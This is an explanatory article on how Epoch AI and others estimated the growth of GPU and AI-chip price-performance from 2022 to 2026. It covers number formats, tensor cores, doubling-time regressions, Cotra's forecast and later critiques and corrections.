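# Epoch AI's estimates of GPU and AI chip price-performance, 2022 to 2026

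## What is chip price-performance, and why did forecasters want a better estimate?

Chip price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Training and running AI models takes vast amounts of arithmetic, most of which happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built to draw images. New GPUs cost more than old ones, but their speed has risen faster than their price, so a fixed budget buys more computing every year. In 2022, the research group Epoch AI estimated that price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years. By 2026, its estimate was 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, though the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

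### Speed, precision and price

The usual unit of chip speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. An operation is one addition or one multiplication, and a floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation: some digits and an exponent. A trillion operations a second is one TFLOP/s. (FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations, not a speed.)

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. FP32, or single precision, uses 32 bits, and FP16, or half precision, uses 16. INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits, and FP4 stores floating-point numbers in 4. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but it also allows smaller circuits and reduces the data a chip has to move. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Neural networks tolerate low precision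 well, so the common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Tensor cores are units on the chip that do little except multiply matrices, the operation that dominates machine learning. Their basic step is the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one go and counts as two operations. Tensor cores take up room on the chip. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) explains that a chip has a limited number of transistors, and those that serve one kind of arithmetic are not available for another.

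The speeds in these estimates are nearly always peak performance, which is calculated from a chip's specification rather than measured. AI Impacts reproduces the calculation for an older Nvidia chip, the Tesla K40. It has 15 processor blocks, each with 64 double-precision (64-bit) units. Each unit completes one fused multiply-add per clock cycle, which counts as two operations, and the clock runs at 745 million cycles per second. Multiplying these numbers gives a peak of 1.43 TFLOP/s. Real programs fall short of the peak, sometimes far short, because units sit idle while they wait for data.

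Price-performance is a chip's peak performance divided by its price, in FLOP/s per dollar. The price is normally the purchase price alone. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart built on Epoch's data, adjusts the price for inflation but leaves out the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings.

At a round price of $30,000, the H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, provides 2.2 billion FLOP/s per dollar in FP32, based on a peak of about 67 TFLOP/s. In FP16 on the tensor cores, its peak is about 990 TFLOP/s, or 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Halving the bits accounts for a factor of two in this fifteenfold difference, and the tensor cores account for the remaining factor of roughly seven. The FP16 figure is more relevant to AI work. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the growth of training compute, for example, counts an H100 as 10^15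 operations per second in BF16, another 16-bit format. Epoch lists the H100 at $34,000 on release, which lowers both figures by about an eighth but doesn't change the ratio.

If an analyst used FP32 speeds for the oldest chips in a dataset and tensor-core FP16 speeds for chips ten years newer, a fifteenfold difference between the two measures would by itself add the equivalent of a doubling every 2.6 years to the trend. Some of that would be real progress for AI developers, since the old chips had no tensor cores. But introducing tensor cores is a one-time gain, separate from any fall in the price of FP32 arithmetic.

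### From a cloud of chips to a growth rate

To estimate a trend, analysts plot the price-performance of each chip against its release date. Growth of this kind compounds, so they take the logarithm first and then find the straight line that fits the points best:

log10(P) = a + b × t

Here P is FLOP/s per dollar, t is the release date in years, and the slope b is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so a doubling time of T years means b = 0.301/T. Yearly growth is 2^(1/T) − 1. A doubling time of 2.5 years means a gain of 0.12 orders of magnitude, or 32%, per year.

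Even careful people have confused the rise in performance per dollar with the fall in price. If performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, the price of a fixed amount of performance falls by 1 − 1/1.30, or about 23%, a year. A 30% fall in price is the same as a rise of about 43% in performance per dollar.

Fitting a line to data from many chips is useful because a growth rate calculated from only two depends on which two are compared. In one article, Epoch AI reports that the H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That gain over six years implies a doubling about every year and a half. Yet the same article puts the long-run doubling time at roughly 2.5 years, which would have given only about a fivefold gain over the same period. The article doesn't specify the number format used for the seventeenfold comparison, and a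 change of format between the two chips could account for much of the difference.

Small differences in the growth rate become large over time. Price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years grows 16-fold in a decade, while growth of 49% a year gives about 54-fold. That difference matters to forecasters estimating what a billion dollars of chips will be able to do in ten years.

### Cotra's forecast

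Ajeya Cotra made the question pressing with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training might take, using comparisons with the human brain, the genome and evolution. She then estimated when that much computation would become affordable. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on her model and its hardware assumptions, describes this second step as the product of three factors: how much computation a dollar buys, how many dollars someone will spend, and how much more each operation achieves as algorithms improve.

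Cotra measured the first part in FLOP per dollar, the total number of operations a dollar buys. Converting FLOP/s per dollar to FLOP per dollar requires assuming how long the chip runs and what fraction of its peak it reaches. Cotra assumed a fraction of about a third. An H100 that cost $30,000 and ran for three years at a third of its tensor-core FP16 peak would deliver about 10^18 operations per dollar, excluding electricity.

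She assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years, levelling off after six orders of magnitude of progress by 2100. She chose this rate by judgement rather than by fitting a line to data. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she placed it between Moore's law, which she read as a doubling every one to two years, and the doubling every three to four years that she thought described 2008 to 2018. (Moore's law actually says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) She also sketched where the gains might come from over the next 20 years or so: a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chip designs aimed at deep learning, and three further factors of 2 from cheaper production and research costs that manufacturers could spread over longer product lives. Those multiply to 144, or a doubling every 2.8 years, which roughly agrees with her assumed rate,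 though both figures are her own guesses.

According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra acknowledged that the price forecast was probably the least informed part of her model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports that she spent most of her time on how much computation training would need, and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

If hardware price-performance alone had to provide a millionfold improvement, it would take 50 years at a steady 2.5-year doubling time, 30 years at 1.5 and nearly 90 at 4.4. Cotra's model also includes spending and algorithms, so changing the doubling time moves her dates, but by less than this. Other forecasters didn't converge on her number. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with answers from a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022, where one question asked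 for the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median answers of the superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, implied that prices would halve only every 4.1 years.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged Cotra's guess about hardware prices to be close, but her guess about algorithms to be far off, since she expected about 30% progress a year and the later estimate was 200%. The post used Epoch's figures for the comparison, so its verdict on her price assumption is only as good as Epoch's estimates. It also quotes a criticism by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn that Cotra entered the price halving time as a single value instead of a range, which made the whole forecast look more certain than it was. But to enter a range, she would have needed evidence about how wide it should be.

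### The estimates before 2022

That evidence was mixed. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century (a doubling time of 1.2 years), but only tenfold every 10 to 16 years over the most recent six to eight years (a doubling time of 3 to 5 years). In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, estimated a doubling time of 1.5 years for GPUs in FP32. Epoch AI later found problems in the group's estimates, and the group corrected them.

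The most detailed attempt was the 2020 AI Impacts study, whose primary author was Asya Bergal (Epoch cites it as Bergal 2019). Bergal looked at both release prices, which manufacturers suggested at launch, and what she called active prices, at which shops and resellers later sold the chips. For active prices, she collected 38,138 price points on 352 GPUs, discarded the cheapest 5% in each short period to remove unusually low prices, and fitted a line through the cheapest remaining hardware. She trusted the active prices more because they were closer to what buyers paid. However, they came from essentially one website, and the data didn't show how many chips were on sale at each price or what companies paid for bulk orders.

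She concluded that the price of a given speed falls tenfold in about 17 years for FP32, 10 years for FP16, and 5 years for FP16 fused multiply-adds, the operation that tensor cores speed up. The trend depends on the number format, just as the H100's price-performance does. AI Impacts suspected that the faster FP16 trend was partly "catching up", as designers gave more of the chip to half-precision arithmetic, rather than deeper technological progress.

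Epoch, when it reviewed this earlier work in 2022, listed different figures for Bergal: doubling times of 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years.

| Estimate | Format | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal, as listed by Epoch AI | FP32 | 4.4 years | 17% | 5-fold |
| Bergal, as listed by Epoch AI | FP16 | 3.0 years | 26% | 10-fold |
| Bergal, as listed by Epoch AI | FP16 fused multiply-add | 1.8 years | 47% | 47-fold |
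| Bergal, from the conclusion at AI Impacts | FP32 | 5.1 years | 15% | 4-fold |
| Bergal, from the conclusion at AI Impacts | FP16 | 3.0 years | 26% | 10-fold |
| Bergal, from the conclusion at AI Impacts | FP16 fused multiply-add | 1.5 years | 58% | 100-fold |
| Median Group | FP32 | 1.5 years | 59% | 100-fold |
| Cotra (assumption) | none specified | 2.5 years | 32% | 16-fold |

The mismatch seems to come from the conversion error described above. Using release prices, Bergal found that the cost of a given speed *fell* by 17%, 26% and 46% a year in the three formats. Treating those percentages as yearly *rises* in performance per dollar gives doubling times of exactly 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years. The correct conversion gives about 3.7, 2.3 and 1.1 years. Epoch's list therefore probably makes Bergal's release-price trends look slower than they were, although her FP32 trend is slower than Cotra's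 2.5 years either way.

Epoch thought Bergal's fastest estimate, for fused multiply-adds, rested on too few data points to support confidence. Bergal had fitted her lines to the best hardware available at each date, which left nine points by Epoch's count. Epoch wrote that it lacked confidence in the existing estimates generally because they varied so much and used small datasets. Even within FP32, they ranged from fourfold to hundredfold growth in a decade.

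### Separating hardware from algorithms

Besides forecasting, price-performance can be used to estimate what past AI systems cost to train. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) combined it with the amount of computation used to train 124 systems to estimate the cost of each final training run. That cost had roughly tripled each year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) later used the decline in hardware prices to estimate algorithmic progress in *The Price of Progress*. The price of getting an AI model to perform at a given level has dropped very fast, partly because chips got cheaper and partly because models and software became more efficient. To isolate the second part, they tracked the cost of running models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while holding the score constant. They included only open-weight models, which anyone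 can download and host, on the theory that competition keeps their price close to the cost of the hardware. Among the models that offered the best score for the money, the price fell by a factor of 4.60 a year. After dividing out the decline in hardware prices, they estimated algorithmic progress at a factor of 3.22 a year.

They assumed that the hardware cost of a fixed level of performance falls 30% each year, so they multiplied 4.60 by 0.7. They cite an Epoch AI note by Robi Rahman, but its title, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. This is the same confusion of rises and falls, but this time it makes hardware progress look faster than Rahman reported. Dividing 4.60 by 1.30 gives algorithmic progress of 3.54 a year instead of 3.22.

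That correction is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% confidence interval around 3.22 runs from 1.54 to 6.75. The rate Gundlach and colleagues applied, equivalent to a 43% yearly rise in performance per dollar, also happens to be closer to Epoch's 2026 figure of 49% than to the one they cited. Still, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.22 as its measure of falling inference prices (the prices of running a trained model) and gives that measure half the weight in its baseline for efficiency progress.

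## How did the 2022 study arrive at a doubling every 2.5 years?

Epoch AI's 2022 estimate came from Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, who wanted a larger dataset than earlier analysts had used. They combined two existing lists of GPUs, cleaned the combined data and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of FP32 speed per dollar against release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 2.46 years, which they rounded to 2.5.

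### Building the dataset

One list, from the Median Group, had 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The other came from *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* by Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019), who had collected specifications of 1,929 GPUs released since 2000. Epoch used 413 of these, from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Sun and colleagues mention recording properties such as transistor counts, clock speeds and power, but not prices. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu don't explain where the prices they used came from, or whether they are launch prices or later retail prices.

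Sun and colleagues also made two choices that lower some of the speeds. They used each chip's base clock rather than its faster boost clock, because a chip can't run at boost speed continuously. For boards with two chips, such as Nvidia's Tesla K80, they counted only one. If Epoch divided one chip's speed by the price of the whole board, its price-performance figures for these boards are half what they should be. Either choice would change the slope of the trend only if it affected old and new chips differently.

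The two lists had 636 entries in total. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu removed duplicates and merged versions of a product with essentially the same specifications, such as the Tesla K40c and K40d. They also dropped everything released before 2006. Programmers could not yet use those chips for general computing, which became practical with Nvidia's CUDA software in 2007. Only one of the 15 or so early entries, the Xbox 360's graphics chip, had a data sheet that gave a theoretical speed to check against. Their third reason, which would be poor on its own, was that the early data "just looks fishy in the graph".

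That left 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The age limit removed very few entries, so most of the 166 dropped must have been duplicates. The merged dataset was only 14% larger than the longer of the two lists.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also deleted the FP16 speeds of 20 GPUs, but kept the GPUs in the dataset. They suspected errors because the listed FP16 speeds were about 60 times lower than the FP32 speeds, while every other GPU was at least as fast in FP16 as in FP32. The deleted values may have been correct, since Nvidia's GeForce 10 series of 2016, sold mainly to gamers, did run FP16 at one sixty-fourth of its FP32 speed. Deleting them was still reasonable, because nobody with such a card would have chosen to work in FP16, and the deletion had no effect on the FP32 result.

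Hobbhahn and Besiroglu don't mention adjusting prices for inflation, whereas AI Impacts converted its prices to 2019 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 2% a year over the period, so if Epoch's prices are unadjusted, correcting them would shorten the doubling time only from 2.46 to about 2.3 years. Speed in the dataset doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar every 2.46, which implies that the average price rose by about 1.8% a year. That is close to general inflation, which is a hint that the prices are unadjusted.

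Most GPUs had no usable price. To check whether this skewed the sample, Epoch AI plotted the speeds of all 1,848 GPUs with known speeds, including those without prices, and found nearly the same trend as for the priced GPUs alone. The priced GPUs tended to be faster, perhaps because popular chips are better documented. The check covered only speed, so the missing prices could still have followed a different trend.

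### The trend for all GPUs and for three subgroups

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted the same kind of line to the whole dataset and to three parts of it.

| Group | GPUs | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar | 95% interval | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 | 33% |
| ML GPUs, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 | 40% |
| Best price-performance each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 | 26% |
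| GPUs with FP16 speeds, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 | 35% |

The ML GPUs came from an earlier Epoch survey of 75 papers that presented milestone machine-learning models. The researchers behind those models had used 42 GPUs, 26 of which were in the dataset. Anyone forecasting AI might prefer this trend line because it is based on the chips that AI researchers used.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred the slower figure for all GPUs, because researchers' buying habits may have changed. The older ML GPUs had middling price-performance, while the newest were among the best. If laboratories put more effort and money into getting good GPUs as the field grew, the ML trend would rise faster than the hardware improved. A small shift could explain the gap between 2.07 and 2.46 years, which adds up to a factor of 1.7 over a decade, since GPUs released around the same time differed in price-performance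 by more than a factor of ten. The gap could also be chance, because the ML estimate uses only 26 chips and has a wide interval.

Epoch's "top GPUs" are the ones with the best price-performance in each month, not the fastest chips. Their slower growth is slightly harder to dismiss as noise, because the slope differs from that of the full dataset by about two standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent, which is right at the usual threshold for significance. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a follow-up that models raw speed rather than price-performance, shows a similar pattern. The fastest GPUs doubled in speed every 2.69 years and the median GPU every 2.34. Epoch's best guess was that the leading chips had become harder to improve while ordinary ones were still catching up.

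Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no significant difference between FP16 and FP32, so they used FP32, for which they had five times as many chips. That finding is weak evidence that the two formats improved at the same rate, because the FP16 interval runs from 21% to 51% growth a year and the mix of chips seems to have changed. Among the 91 GPUs in the FP16 sample, raw speed doubled only every 2.91 years, slower than speed per dollar, so their average price must have fallen by about 6% a year.

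Epoch AI concluded from the data that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible, and that two years itself was too short. This range is a judgement about all four lines together, since two of the intervals extend both below two years and above three.

### Comparison with Moore's law, Huang's law and Bergal

Moore's law describes transistor density, which doubles every two years. To compare it with GPU speed, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that speed doubles at the same rate. GPU speed in their dataset doubled every 2.31 years, with an interval of 2.14 to 2.51, which is a little slower. Over 15 years, speed would grow about 180-fold at the Moore's law rate and 90-fold at the rate in the dataset.

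Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a doubling every 1.08 years. That would have meant more than 15,000-fold growth over the same 15 years. Epoch judged that the law strongly overstates the long-run trend. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the gap by noting that the law follows the peak speeds of a few recent Nvidia designs and moves from FP16 to FP4 along the way. Since halving the bits usually doubles the speed, that change alone accounts for about a fourfold gain. Huang's law and Epoch's FP32 line therefore describe different things, and both can be roughly right.

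Epoch AI contrasted its FP16 result with the 1.8-year doubling time it listed for Asya Bergal's FP16 fused multiply-add series at AI Impacts, and suspected that her nine data points explained the difference. But 1.8 years lies inside Epoch's FP16 interval, so Epoch's data couldn't rule it out. Bergal's series also included tensor cores, which Epoch's left out, and they were the main reason her trend was so steep.

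After correcting the conversion error in Epoch's list, Bergal's release-price trend for ordinary FP16 matches Epoch's. Her corrected FP32 trend is still slower, doubling every 3.7 years. But she tracked the best value at each date, so her trend should be compared with Epoch's 2.95 years for the best value each month rather than 2.46 years. The gap is therefore much smaller than it appears in Epoch's table.

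### Objections that could change the slope

When Epoch published the study, a reader noticed that the points before 2008 seemed to follow a different pattern and suggested fitting the later years separately. Judging by eye, the reader expected those years to show a doubling time of more than four years. This is the most serious of the readers' objections, because a steep start can make the whole fitted trend steeper. If price-performance had doubled only every four years from 2008 to 2021, it would have grown less than tenfold. Matching Epoch's overall trend would then have required a sevenfold jump in the first two years.

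Some evidence supports the suspicion. AI Impacts excluded its own data from before late 2007 because it believed that the steep fall in prices there came from a lack of data. Its release prices for 2011 to 2019 imply that FP32 price-performance doubled about every four years. Cotra also thought that progress from 2008 to 2018 was slower than the 2.5-year doubling she assumed for the period around 2025, so Epoch's result matched her forecast but was faster than her estimate of past progress. However, AI Impacts tracked only the best price-performance at each date, which also improved more slowly in Epoch's data, and AI Impacts' data ended before the GPUs of late 2020 and 2021. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published no separate fit for the years after 2008.

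Nobody outside Epoch could easily check the estimate. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu linked to the code behind their charts but wrote that they couldn't publish the data, and a reader who asked about a public version got no answer in the discussion. AI Impacts had shared its data. Without the dataset, others can only guess at the answers to the questions about early chips, inflation and the source of the prices, though this doesn't mean the slope is wrong.

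The weighting of the chips also matters, because a simple regression counts a GPU that hardly anyone bought as much as one that filled data centres. Del Sozzo and colleagues make this criticism of later work on machine-learning hardware, but it applies equally to the 2022 study. They looked only at 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs and found that FP32 speed doubled every 1.67 years and release prices, unadjusted for inflation, doubled every 5.03 years. Dividing the speed trend by the price trend gives a doubling of speed per dollar about every 2.5 years. This matches Epoch's result partly by luck, because Del Sozzo and colleagues include tensor cores in their FP32 speeds from 2020 onwards. Without them, data-centre chips would have improved more slowly than Epoch's average.

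The reader who questioned the points before 2008 also asked whether three significant figures made sense when the data scattered over more than a factor of ten. The slope can still be precise, because fitting 470 points over 15 years averages out much of the noise. But the interval around 2.46 years extends about 10% on either side, so the last digit means little. (For FP16, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu give 2.30 years in their table and 2.32 in their text.) The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because GPUs of the same generation share a design and a manufacturing process and so provide less information than the same number of independent observations would. These problems make the slope less certain but don't shift the estimate up or down.

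### Objections to its interpretation

Readers also asked why the Huang's law line began where it did on Epoch's chart, since a different starting height could have brought it closer to the data. Epoch started all the comparison lines at the same point on the left-hand side. Moving a line up or down changes how well it appears to fit the data but not its slope, which is what Epoch was comparing.

The study's neglect of memory matters more to anyone using the figure. A chip can only work on numbers as fast as its memory supplies them, and a large model may not fit on a cheap card. A reader gave the example of two Nvidia cards from 2020, the RTX 3080 with 10 gigabytes of memory and the RTX 3090 with 24. Their FP32 speeds are similar, but they launched at $699 and $1,499, so the 3080 looks about 80% better in FLOP/s per dollar. A researcher whose model needs 20 gigabytes would still buy the 3090.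 The slope correctly measures growth in peak speed per dollar, but useful work per dollar may not have grown at the same rate. Hobbhahn later accepted that FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning.

In 2023, *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* objected to using any doubling-time estimate of two to three years to predict the future. On a chart of computing since 1900, popularised by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the essay put it at 0.93 years by 2023. The essay argued that a dataset covering only GPUs captures one technology as it matures and misses the next. Its curve implied roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold from a steady exponential. However, its author had fitted the curve by eye, and commenters pointed out that there was no theoretical reason for that shape and that transistors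 can't become smaller than atoms. The dispute is about extrapolation, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had said they weren't attempting.

### The outlook in 2022

When readers asked about the future, the authors tentatively answered that the trend was more likely to slow than speed up. One reader had pointed to forecasts that the next generation of chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, would cost more per transistor than the one before it.

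In a follow-up based on 1,948 GPUs, Epoch AI gave a physical reason to expect a slowdown. It found that two features, the number of cores and the size of the transistors, explained 95% of the variation in FP32 speed (on a logarithmic scale and without tensor cores). It then extended both trends until transistors approached the size of a silicon atom and designers could no longer fit more cores into the same number of transistors. The model's speeds levelled off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, only 1.5 to 15 times the FP32 peak of an H100. The model did not include 3D-stacked chips or any technology that might replace today's transistors.

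It also left out prices, which Epoch had wanted to forecast but found too hard to predict. The follow-up puts the limit at 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use, but that appears to be a GPU's total output over those three years, not yet divided by its price. For a $10,000 chip, the limit would be 10^18 to 10^19 operations per dollar.

In the discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance*, one of its authors recalled that people had originally thought Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years was too conservative. The author now thought it was "probably insufficiently conservative in the long run", but that specialised chips or other breakthroughs might still shorten the doubling time to two years or less.

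## What did the 2023 study add about tensor cores and low-precision arithmetic?

Soon after Epoch AI published a follow-up study in November 2023, Marius Hobbhahn criticised his own 2022 work in a comment beneath it. He still thought it was accurate in a narrow technical sense, but worried that it had misled readers without a background in machine learning. He wrote that FP32 is "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML" because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter number formats, and that he and Besiroglu had known this at the time. The slow FP32 trend had led Hobbhahn himself to believe that AI progress came mostly from spending more on larger training runs. He still thought spending mattered most, but now believed that effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law.

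Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos wrote the follow-up, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). They measured how much faster chips run in lower-precision formats, but they had data on too few chips to estimate how quickly speed in those formats was growing, so their headline figure for price-performance was still in FP32.

### The chips and their prices

Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos used two datasets. They compiled the first themselves, from 47 GPUs and other AI chips that researchers commonly used in notable machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. Unlike the 2022 data, this list was public. The second contained 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, based on the list by Sun and colleagues. Because it includes no newer chips, its doubling time of 2.5 years for general GPUs essentially repeats the 2022 result.

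Where possible, Epoch took a chip's release price, adjusted it for inflation and spread it over two years of use. For chips with no clear release price, such as Google's TPUs, which customers can only rent, Epoch took Google Cloud's rental price on 3 July 2023 and assumed that 40% of it was profit, so a chip that rented for $1 an hour counted as costing 60 cents. Epoch based the 40% on the 37% discount that Google gave customers who committed to a year's rental, treating that discount as a lower bound on Google's normal margin.

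If the true margin was higher, the rented chips were better value than these figures suggest. Rental prices also cover electricity, cooling and buildings, which purchase prices leave out, and this too makes rented chips look worse. Google may have cut rental prices for older chips by 2023, which could make those chips look better value than they were.

Spreading the price over two years also changed the unit to total FLOP per dollar, as in Cotra's forecast. The best chip in the dataset by this measure was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card with a peak FP32 speed of about 61 TFLOP/s. Running at full speed for two years (63 million seconds), the card would complete about 3.8 × 10^21 operations, or 3.8 × 10^18 per dollar at a price of about $1,000. Epoch AI lists 4.2 × 10^18, and the inflation adjustment could explain the difference.

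The assumed lifetime multiplies the result for every purchased chip by the same number, so it doesn't affect how fast those results grow. The totals are optimistic, though, because machine-learning training typically reaches only 20% to 70% of peak performance, according to Epoch AI.

### The FP32 trend barely moved

The 2023 study found that FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for the 33 machine-learning chips with prices, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. The 2022 study had found a doubling time of 2.07 years from 26 chips, with a 95% interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. At equal coverage, the two intervals are about the same width, so the larger sample added almost no precision.

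At any given date, the machine-learning chips offered less FP32 speed per dollar than other GPUs. Epoch AI suggested two reasons. FP32 speeds don't reflect the tensor cores that buyers of these chips pay for, and large training runs also need plenty of memory and fast links between chips. Nvidia's NVLink moves 900 gigabytes a second in and out of an H100, seven times as much as the standard PCIe connection. A cheap consumer card can therefore offer more FLOP per dollar and still be a poor choice for a cluster of thousands.

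### How much faster the shorter formats are

Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos measured the gain from shorter number formats by comparing each chip's speed in those formats with its FP32 speed. A chip's price is the same whichever format it uses, so a chip that is eight times as fast in FP16 as in FP32 also does eight times as much arithmetic per dollar in FP16.

| Format, on tensor cores | Average speedup over FP32 | Speedup on the H100 | Years of FP32 progress equal to the average speedup |
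|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5 times | 7 times | 5.3 |
| FP16 | 8 times | 15 times | 6.9 |
| INT8 | 13 times | 30 times | 8.5 |
| INT4 | 18 times | not given | 9.6 |

TF32 is an Nvidia format that keeps the range of FP32 but drops 13 of its 32 bits just before the multiplication. The last column is based on the study's finding that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. Epoch AI gave the equivalent as three to nine years, but its own averages give five to nearly ten years.

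These averages come from very few chips, as the dataset had TF32 speeds for only seven, tensor-core FP16 speeds for eight and INT8 speeds for ten. The comparison also left out chips that ran no faster in a shorter format, so the averages describe chips with dedicated support for these formats and would be too high for the whole market. The study's summary gives the FP16 gain as roughly tenfold, but its detailed comparison gives eightfold, a figure the authors called very speculative.

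The speedups are two to four times larger than predicted by the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the speed. One reason is that an FP32 multiplier takes up roughly five times the area of an FP16 one, even though its numbers have only twice as many bits. Tensor cores also need fewer instructions and less data movement for each multiplication, and Nvidia designed the H100 with these formats in mind.

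The choice of format can change which chip is the best buy. At launch prices, the Radeon did about a fifth more operations per dollar than Nvidia's RTX 4090 in FP32, but the 4090 did about ten times as many in INT4. Epoch AI described INT4 as common in training, but said in a footnote that even INT8 was not widely used for that. The tenfold advantage is therefore more relevant to running finished models. For training in FP16, the 4090's advantage would have been much smaller.

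### A one-time gain is not a growth rate

The eightfold speedup is a one-time gain, but while buyers are still switching from FP32 to tensor-core FP16, it looks just like faster growth.

If buyers switched gradually over the seven years from 2016, when the new formats began to appear, to 2023, an eightfold gain works out to 35% a year. FP32 price-performance was already growing by 39% a year, so together they give 1.35 × 1.39, or growth of about 87% a year and a doubling every 1.1 years. This is an illustration, since nobody measured how quickly buyers switched. Spread over ten years, the same gain would give a combined rate of 71% a year.

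Either rate lasts only while number formats keep shrinking. Growth of 87% a year for another decade would give a 530-fold improvement, while 39% a year would give a 27-fold improvement. Even if Hobbhahn is right that FP32 understates past progress, the faster rate may be a bad guide to the future.

In November 2026, Epoch AI wrote that most of the easy gains from lower precision appeared to have been captured by 2025. By the rule of thumb, going from 4 bits to a single bit would bring only another factor of four, if models could tolerate it. Designers can still devote more of a chip to its shortest format. Nvidia's B300 of 2025, for example, is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. But this approach is also limited, because the space has to come from something else on the chip.

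### Memory improved more slowly

Across the 47 machine-learning chips, memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) each doubled about every four years. That is a gain of less than sixfold over a decade, while FP32 speed grew about twentyfold. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

Tensor cores further widen the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second. To use the chip fully, a program has to perform about 80 operations on each number it reads in ordinary FP32, and about 600 in tensor-core FP16. Large matrix multiplications can reach this level because they use each number many times, but other work leaves the tensor cores idle part of the time. A 16-bit number takes half as long to read as a 32-bit one, but the arithmetic speeds up by much more than a factor of two. The eightfold average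 is therefore an upper limit on what a typical program gains.

FP32 operations per watt doubled every 3.0 years for machine-learning chips, more slowly than operations per dollar of hardware. Price-performance would therefore have grown a little more slowly if it had included the cost of electricity as well as the purchase price.

### A test on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

The 2023 study did not establish how fast price-performance had grown for buyers who adopted the new formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues offered an answer in January 2026, estimating that speed doubled every 1.44 years in FP16 and every 1.69 years in FP32. In May, they revised these figures to 1.43 and 1.67 years.

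Del Sozzo and colleagues built one continuous series for each number format, using whichever part of the chip was fastest at the time. The FP16 series begins with FP32 speeds, because GPUs before 2016 had no FP16 hardware and gained no speed from shorter numbers. It switches to ordinary FP16 units in 2016 and to tensor cores in 2017. They argue that ordinary units and tensor cores belong in one series because they compete for the same space on the chip, whereas Epoch analyses the two separately.

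Of the 102 GPUs in the revised study, 68 had a release price, ranging from $1,300 to $55,000. The prices came from the hardware databases TechPowerUp and VideoCardz and from other websites and datasets, including Epoch's, so the two groups' price data overlap. Nvidia usually doesn't announce official prices for its top data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues concede that a launch price for such a chip is largely theoretical.

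The 2023 study's figures for speed differ greatly from those in Epoch's later hardware database, which covered about 170 devices, but its figures for price-performance differ much less.

| Yearly growth | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 36% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 28% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 30% |

The gap shrinks because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also became more expensive. Their speed increased faster than that of the mix of chips in Epoch's database, but their release prices rose by about 15% a year, which offset much of the advantage. Prices for the fastest GPU of each year rose by 23% a year, so buyers who always chose the fastest model saw performance per dollar improve two to three percentage points a year more slowly than it did across the data-centre range as a whole.

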